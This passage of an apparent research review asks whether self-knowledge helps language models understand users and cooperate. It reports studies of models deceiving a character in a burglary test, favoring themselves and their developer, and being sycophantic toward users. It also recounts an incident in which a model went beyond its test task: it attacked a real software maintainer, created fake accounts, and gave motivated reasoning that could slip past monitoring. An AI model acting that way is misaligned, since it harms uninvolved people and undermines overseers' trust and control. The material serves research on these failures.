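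This looks like projection by systems that find the questions easy, but a model that knew exactly which questions it found hard, and assumed students found the same ones hard, would have done worse. When Li and colleagues ranked the questions by how often the models got them wrong, the ranking matched students' difficulties even less well than the models' estimates did. The projection formula implies this result when the other person is unlike the predictor.

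Li and colleagues also found that a model's difficulty estimates barely predicted its own mistakes, and called this a lack of introspection. That description seems too strong, because a model could estimate well what students find hard without predicting its own mistakes. Averaging each model's estimates for several imagined types of student raised the mean correlation to 0.35, without any training in self-knowledge.

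Models can also judge a difference correctly and then fail to act on it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters who couldn't hear or understand something in the scene. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said. Each scene had a second version with a different object and place, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

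Across 11 open models, characters revealed what was said in a language they didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. When asked separately, most models correctly said that the character hadn't understood. In the scenes where they got this right, the rate was still 68 points above guessing, so better noticing or judging wouldn't have fixed these cases.

Five of the six proprietary models Zhang tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely made this mistake, so it isn't inevitable. But avoiding it sometimes depended on formatting. Changing only the layout of the scene information raised the leak in one open model, Gemma-4-31B, from 0 to 62 points on speech the character couldn't hear. Zhang's most reliable fix was to give the model only what its character could perceive, which reduced the average leak from 61 points to zero in a second set of scenes. Role-play may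 exaggerate the problem, since fiction often tells readers things the characters don't know, and models writing the line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much.

### How models represent what other people believe

Researchers study these representations with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something, such as a character's belief, from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk and either sees or doesn't see a coworker swap it for almond milk. In Mistral-7B, a small model, many attention heads (components that move information between words) carried information about what was actually in the jug. Most heads carried none about what Noor believed, but probes on a few in the middle layers predicted her belief correctly more than 80% of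 the time.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by pushing its activations in the direction their probe associated with a character holding a false belief. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while pushing in random directions left it at 33%. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the gain may have come from a general tendency to say that characters are mistaken.

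Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added control tasks to check whether such results were just spurious correlations. They found that larger and fine-tuned models represent others' beliefs better, but that these representations change with the wording of the prompt. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of what is actually true in a story are more stable.

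Zhu and colleagues describe the model's representation of what is really in the jug as the model's own belief. But any reader of the story would know what the jug contains, so finding that representation isn't evidence of introspection.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models keep belief and reality apart. Their models read stories such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The two facts came in random order so that the models couldn't reliably answer by repeating the last color. The researchers copied small parts of the model's activity from one story into another. One part held a color, and changing it affected answers about reality as much as answers about Anna's belief. Another part, active when the model processed the question, determined whether it reported the belief or the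 reality. This is a little like Gordon's proposal that people use one set of facts for everyone and mark the exceptions, although the experiment did not examine the model's own beliefs.

Steele and colleagues found this mechanism in base models, which have learned only to predict text. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models in the Olmo2 family do better on false-belief tasks. So models can learn to track people's beliefs from text, with no introspection training. Someone who favors the self-first view could reply that in much of this text, people describe their own minds. That would make human introspection useful to models without requiring the models to introspect.

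Users are harder to study than characters because no narrator says what they know. In 2024, researchers reported probes that could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without any language model, and it reached 92 to 98% accuracy. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the wording revealed the attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether Llama has a model of its user.

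*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) tried to avoid this by studying expertise that speakers never stated. In 28 dialogues between personas ranging from high-school student to professor, a probe on an early layer of Llama-3.3-70B identified the partner's level 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a classifier using surface features and 25% for guessing. Changing the activations at that early layer barely affected the final layer, but the same kind of change halfway through the network had a large effect. Some of this difference is expected, since fewer layers remain to overwrite a later change. Even so, the result is a warning that a model may represent something about its user at a layer where it isn't yet using that information.

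*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) provides better evidence that user models affect behavior. Its method rewrites what a model has inferred about its user, and rewriting the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request.

### Where simulated users differ from real ones

Developers often test AI agents by having language models play the users, which also tests how well those models understand people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on 18 online-shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. With American customers, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

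Part of this gap would appear even with perfect simulators, because the researchers classified each task by only five simulated runs, and a task could fail all five by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the simulations were off by an average of 20 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English.

In Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, six models predicted how 391 British people's opinions would change after they read Reddit comments. When given each person's starting opinion, five had no systematic bias in either direction, but the size of their errors for individuals varied considerably from model to model. Telling the models about people's demographics and personalities didn't reliably help.

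A simulator that shares the agent's assumptions is a particular problem because its questions may never cover what the agent leaves out. If this happened often, GPT-4o should have done unusually well with customers played by GPT-4o, but it had no obvious advantage with them in Seshadri and colleagues' study. It succeeded on 68% of tasks when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, 71% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, differences in the simulators' ability could have hidden an advantage.

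*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much simulators share errors with one another, but not how much they share errors with a model under test. Six models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries. 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six, and about two thirds of that common part was the same in every country, so a simulator from another company is not an independent check.

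### Projection or a common training bias

The models might share errors because they project similar opinions onto people, or because they learned the same mistaken picture of people from similar training data. Researchers could test this with questions on which the models disagree. Suppose one model favors a longer school year, another opposes it, and both predict what the same parents think. If the first overestimates parents' support and the second underestimates it, they are probably projecting. If both overestimate it, a bias learned from similar data is more likely. Researchers could also train a model to change its opinion and see whether its predictions about parents shift the same way, although the training might affect those predictions directly.

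The answer matters because self-knowledge would mainly help with projection. To correct a common bias, developers need data about people. Zerhoudi measured the simulators' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five others. This correction used no self-knowledge and reduced the average error from 19 percentage points to 13.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know

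*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that giving models accurate information about their own responses did reduce a bias towards users. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both sides of each, labeled "my side" and "their side", and asked who was right. They then swapped the labels to measure how much the models favored the user. For GPT-4.1, the difference was 9.3 logits (units of log odds), where an impartial judge would score 0. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine not knowing, reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favor the other person by 5.9 logits.

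The models were also bad at predicting their own unbiased decisions. In a separate experiment on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.9 logits from those it gave when it couldn't see the applicant's race and gender. When the researchers asked what it would have decided without that information, its answers were off by 9.2 logits.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the actual answer of a copy of itself that had seen the dispute with neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 agreed with its copy 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, and both became much less sycophantic than under any of the instructions. They still tended to follow the copy more often when it sided with the user (83% against 76% for GPT-4.1). The researchers had to supply the copy's answer because the models rarely queried the copy themselves in these disputes,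 and often left out necessary details when they did.

This is good evidence that access to its own counterfactual answer can reduce a model's sycophancy, but the method isn't introspection, because anyone with access to the model could run the same query. The copy's answer also corrected the model's verdict without giving it any information about the user. The method is further limited for Sam's tutor because hiding part of a prompt doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A copy that hasn't seen the proof can still draw on the fact that odd numbers have odd squares.

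### A test with three kinds of training

Binder, Karvonen, Zeng and their colleagues all trained models to predict their own behavior, but they scored them on predicting models rather than users. To test whether such training improves user modeling, researchers could take copies of one model and give each the same amount of one kind of training:

- predicting its own answers
- predicting another model's answers
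- an unrelated task, such as predicting tomorrow's weather from past records

The other model might resemble people more closely, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with the two models' roles reversed. They should also train several copies in each group, since copies with the same training can differ by chance. Before testing user modeling, they would need a cross-prediction control to confirm that the first group had gained privileged access to its own answers.

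All the copies would then work with students whose data was not used in training. Each copy would use a student's earlier answers to predict which steps of a new proof the student could justify, and the student would then try to justify them. Each copy would also list the unstated facts in its own proof and write an explanation for that student. These tasks would give separate scores for noticing, judging and acting. To count as user modeling, the predictions would have to beat both a rule that always predicts the typical student's result and a classifier that uses only the student's wording.

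A test with about 200 students and 20 steps per student would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two copies, if exactly one of them is right on about a fifth of the steps.

If the first two groups improved equally and the weather group didn't, practice at predicting language models would be enough, even if the model wasn't predicting itself. This is plausible, since Zeng and colleagues found no consistent self-advantage after training. If only the first group improved, researchers could check which students the model understood better. A gain mainly with students who resemble the model would point to sharper projection, as in the proposed trial with people, while a gain mainly with the others would suggest the model had learned to set its own view aside.

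## Training introspection to make AI systems cooperative

An AI tutor that knows exactly what Sam doesn't understand could use this to help him or to sell him lessons he doesn't need. So even if training in self-knowledge improved a system's understanding of people, the system might not become more cooperative. Self-modeling could lead to cooperation by three routes:

- Prediction: an agent that models itself may get better at working out what its partners know, want and will do.
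- Predictability: it may become easier for its partners to predict, so they can plan around it.
- Concern: it may come to give its partners' interests some of the weight it gives its own.

Better prediction is as useful for deceiving people as for helping them. Maxi's sister needs to know where he believes his chocolate is, whether she wants to lie to him about it or correct him. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compared what 18 models said they would do in a simple game with what they did. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in eight of them. The reminder contained no information about their opponents, so it presumably changed what the models were willing to do, not how well they could predict their opponents.

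Predictability helps partners who want to coordinate, and an attention schema may have helped small networks in this way. But it doesn't make an agent cooperative, since an agent that always cheats is also perfectly predictable.

Concern for a partner, unlike skill at predicting it, changes what an agent is trying to achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent values a point for its partner *w* times as much as a point for itself. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so the agent should cooperate if *w* is above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so the agent should cooperate if *w* is above 1/4. An agent with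 *w* above 2/3 therefore does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, and doesn't need to predict its partner's choice. If *w* is 0, the agent does better by defecting, however well it predicts.

When two agents play a game repeatedly, even one with no concern for its partner may cooperate so that the partner keeps cooperating. To measure concern, researchers should look at what an agent gives up for a partner who can't find out or return the favor.

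Kuhn and colleagues' system learned to imitate another agent despite a decoy. They describe this task as "purely epistemic", so it falls under prediction. They eventually want the system to act on a combination of the other agent's policy and its own, but they leave open how to combine them. The method would largely determine whether the system was helpful. For example, if two people are about to collide and one plans to step left and the other right, averaging their plans would leave both standing still.

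### Self-other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models honest by training them to process text about others more like text about themselves. The idea comes from brain research showing that people who have done extremely altruistic things have more overlap between self and other in the anterior insula, while people with psychopathic traits have less overlap in their responses to pain.

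The training works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. Run the model on the prompt about itself and record its activations at one layer.
3. Run it on the prompt about Bob and record the same activations.
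4. Calculate how far apart the two sets are.
5. Adjust the model slightly to bring them closer together, then repeat with other objects and wordings.

The quantity that training reduces is

L = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*_self − *a*_other)²

where *a*_self and *a*_other are the activations of the same unit on the two prompts, and the sum runs over all *n* units. Nothing in this training shows the model an honest answer.

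In the test scenario, the model was in a house with Bob, a burglar, and both wanted to steal an expensive object. Only the model knew which of two rooms held it. The model counted as deceiving Bob if, when he asked, it recommended the room with a cheap object. The table shows how often each model deceived him.

| Model | Before training | Before training, when asked to be honest | After training |
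|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

On a general conversation test scored out of 10, the two larger models' scores fell by about 0.4, while Mistral's didn't fall. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives Mistral's deception rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after. The size of the reduction therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

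Carauleanu and colleagues also changed the burglar's name, the wording of his request and whether he wanted to "steal" the object or just wanted it. Across these variations, deception after training averaged 12% for Mistral, 10% for Gemma and 1% for CalmeRys. In a less similar story about a treasure hunt, training reduced deception from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but left it at 99.7% in Mistral. In a story about escaping from a room, Mistral still deceived Bob 59% of the time.

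These effects are large, but the models may be giving the honest answer because they treat Bob as themselves. A model choosing a room for itself would pick the one with the expensive object. Bob wants the same object, so a model that projected its own choice onto him would send him to the right room whether or not it was honest. Critics have made a similar point with the example of a model that, when asked to make someone a sandwich, makes one for itself.

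Researchers could test this by giving Bob a different goal. Suppose the model wants a painting and Bob asks where he can find an umbrella. An honest model would send him to the umbrella, and a model that confused him with itself would send him to the painting.

It is also uncertain whether greater overlap caused the improvement in every model. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other did not change in the part of the network that the researchers measured first, but they then found a reduction in the attention layers.

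### Whether overlap makes it harder to tell people apart

If training makes a model represent "you" and "Bob" similarly, the model might lose track of what each believes. Carauleanu and colleagues tested this with a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. All three models scored 100% before training. Afterwards, Mistral and Gemma still scored 100%, and CalmeRys scored 95.2%.

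Carauleanu and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the method can remove unhelpful distinctions between self and other while keeping useful ones. With language models, they changed activations at only one layer and used prompts about a narrow task. For larger experiments, they propose adding a loss term that penalizes any decline in performance.

The results give this reply some support, but the test was easy, because it used one story that every model could already solve. CalmeRys, the model whose deception fell the most, was also the only one that got worse at solving the story. A harder test would be Ackerman's game, in which a model must track which players left the room before an object moved.

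In a second experiment, the researchers placed two small agents, one blue and one red, in a simulated space with a goal and a trap. Only the blue agent could tell the goal from the trap, so the red agent followed it. Rewarding the blue agent when the red one was near the trap taught it to lead the red one there. The researchers then trained the blue agent to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was nearby, with an added term that kept its movements close to what they had been. It came to behave like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

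Here, "overlap" mostly means not reacting to the other agent. A blue agent that ignores the red one goes straight to the goal, and the red one benefits by following it. This behavior is honest, but it isn't concern, and it would be no use if the red agent needed help. Carauleanu and colleagues could reliably identify deceptive agents by their low overlap because only a deceptive agent had to change course when it had a follower.

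Another objection is that further learning might undo the training. An agent with a lot of overlap might expect to enjoy a cookie that its friend eats. When it got no pleasure, ordinary learning would teach it to separate its friend's rewards from its own. People keep some overlap despite this pressure, but the human brain may have special mechanisms that protect that overlap.

Kuhn and colleagues call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it depends on correctly finding a model's representations of itself and others. *The Pain Axis* (2026) offers some evidence that most models have such representations. It identified a direction in models' activations that responds more strongly to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. The response was weaker in at least 22 of 25 models when users aimed the same insults or harsh criticism at themselves. But swapping "you" for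 "Bob" in a story about a burglary may not isolate the same distinction, and could also change how a model represents grammar or the plot.

### Cooperating with copies

An agent playing against a copy of itself might have a selfish reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, let *p* be the chance that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Then the agent can expect

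- 3*p* points if it cooperates
- *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* points if it defects

Cooperating is better if 3*p* is more than 5 − 4*p*, which means that *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

This reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. Causal decision theorists reject it because they think an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and its choice has no effect on the copy's. Let *q* be the chance that the copy cooperates. Cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so defecting earns 1 + *q* more, whatever the value of *q*. On this view, cooperating because it is evidence that the copy will cooperate is like avoiding the doctor because people who see doctors are more often ill.

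Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that two copies who use it get 3 points each, while two who use causal reasoning get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that each cooperating copy would have got 5 by defecting, given that the other cooperated.

Even if the evidential argument is sound, a high rate of matching isn't enough to justify cooperating. Suppose each copy independently has a 90% chance of cooperating. They will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is above the 5/7 threshold. But if an agent knows this, its own choice gives it no new information about its copy, which will cooperate 90% of the time either way. The agent can therefore expect 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

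An agent that doesn't know how often it cooperates could treat its own choice as a sample of one, as Dawes argued people can reasonably do. It would then estimate a 2/3 chance that the copy would make the same choice, which is still slightly too low to justify cooperating. Better self-knowledge can therefore remove evidence that the agent's choice would otherwise provide about the copy, and with it a possible reason to cooperate. This matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random.

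Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models behave when they think they are playing themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a model's gain for the round was

(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

where *C* was its own contribution and *T* the total. Each contributed point therefore cost a model 0.2 points and gave its opponent 0.8.

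GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to prioritize collective welfare and others to maximize their own payoff. The table shows how telling a model it was playing itself changed its average contribution when both players had the same instruction.

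| Model | Both told to prioritize collective welfare | Both told to maximize their own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

The evidential argument could explain the right-hand column. A selfish model should contribute if it expects its copy to give over a quarter of a point more for each point the model contributes. But the argument can't explain the left-hand column, because a model trying to maximize the total should contribute everything against any opponent. Long and Teplica suggest that the collective-minded models may have been wary of defection. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned playing against themselves, so their motives remain unclear.

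The set-up may also have made the models suspicious, because the researchers repeated the opponent's name every round. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 started counting the reminders. In a second study, the researchers dropped the reminders, reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons, and most of the changes shrank to less than one point. Among pairs of selfish players, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still gave slightly more when told they were playing themselves, but Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave less.

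In a third study, models actually played in groups of four copies. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the collective instruction, knowing this raised its contributions by up to nearly 2.5 points, the opposite of the first study's result. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also gave more, but Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o didn't change significantly. Knowing that they face a copy clearly affects some models, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to generally make them cooperate.

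Training may also affect what a model counts as a copy of itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on statements about what they are. These statements affected whether a model regarded an identical deployment as itself and whether it preferred more copies of itself to exist.

### Favoring oneself

People who rely on AI systems won't always want copies of a system to cooperate. For example, if one copy checks another's work, the user needs it to report mistakes, and a tendency to favor copies of itself could make it less likely to do so.

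*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In most of them, a model saw a list of good and bad words and matched each with one of two names, such as "GPT" and "Gemini". On its public website, GPT-4o matched words in its own favor 98% of the time against Gemini. Through its API, it did so 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

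The researchers suspected the programmers' version lacked information about which model it was. When they told it it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 94%. When they told it it was Gemini, it favored Gemini on nearly every word. Models that identified as Kingo, a fictional system, favored Kingo.

This preference also affected advice. Models rated job applicants who had praised one AI system and dismissed another. They also rated security software and medical chatbots built on different systems. From these ratings, Lehr and colleagues estimated that models favored the option associated with their supposed identity 65.6% of the time. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 64.9%. The differences in ratings were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but could still determine which of two similar applicants was chosen.

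The preference follows whatever name a model has been given, so it requires very little self-knowledge. GPT-4o could not have learned through introspection that it was Gemini, the name it had been given. More accurate introspection therefore might not reduce the bias, which came back when the model learned its true identity.

This also complicates the hope that self-modeling will lead to concern for others. If a model's favorable evaluation of itself extends to whatever it associates with itself, that evaluation may extend to the model's copies and developer before it extends to users.

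### Judging harm and avoiding it

A system may understand that an action would hurt someone and do it anyway. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an example in July 2026 while testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

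During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the test. If it had sincerely believed this, learning the truth should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful and whether the task's rules allowed it.

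After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But adding these facts didn't change how often it attacked when it resumed the task, and it attacked in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, possibly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. The gap also depended on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

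One possible explanation is that the models didn't think about harm unless someone asked. They mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. To test this, researchers could ask the question mid-task and then let the model continue. If attacks became rare, that would mean the models had mainly failed to consider the harm, whereas continued attacks would mean they had considered it but given it too little weight.

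Järviniemi and colleagues favor another explanation for Mythos 5, "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that would let the model continue.

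The replays were simulations, and Mythos 5 may have partly recognized this. It also had conflicting information, because the summaries still contained its earlier claims that the maintainer was a persona. Even so, its separate answers show that it could draw the right conclusion from the same summary.

These answers were judgments about the maintainer, and nobody asked Mythos 5 to predict whether it would attack. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it would have wrongly predicted it wouldn't, and training in self-prediction might have corrected that mistake. But a model that correctly predicts its own harmful behavior may still behave that way. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) scored models on how harmful they described themselves as being. The average rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after training that made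 them misbehave and fell to 0.19 after retraining. The misbehaving models seem to have had some idea that they were harmful, but this didn't stop them from misbehaving.

Accurate self-reports could still make a model safer by helping its overseers predict its behavior. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably have missed similar behavior in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. If a model could report "I'm treating this person as simulated because that lets me finish the task," a monitor could act on that report, even if the model had no concern for the person.
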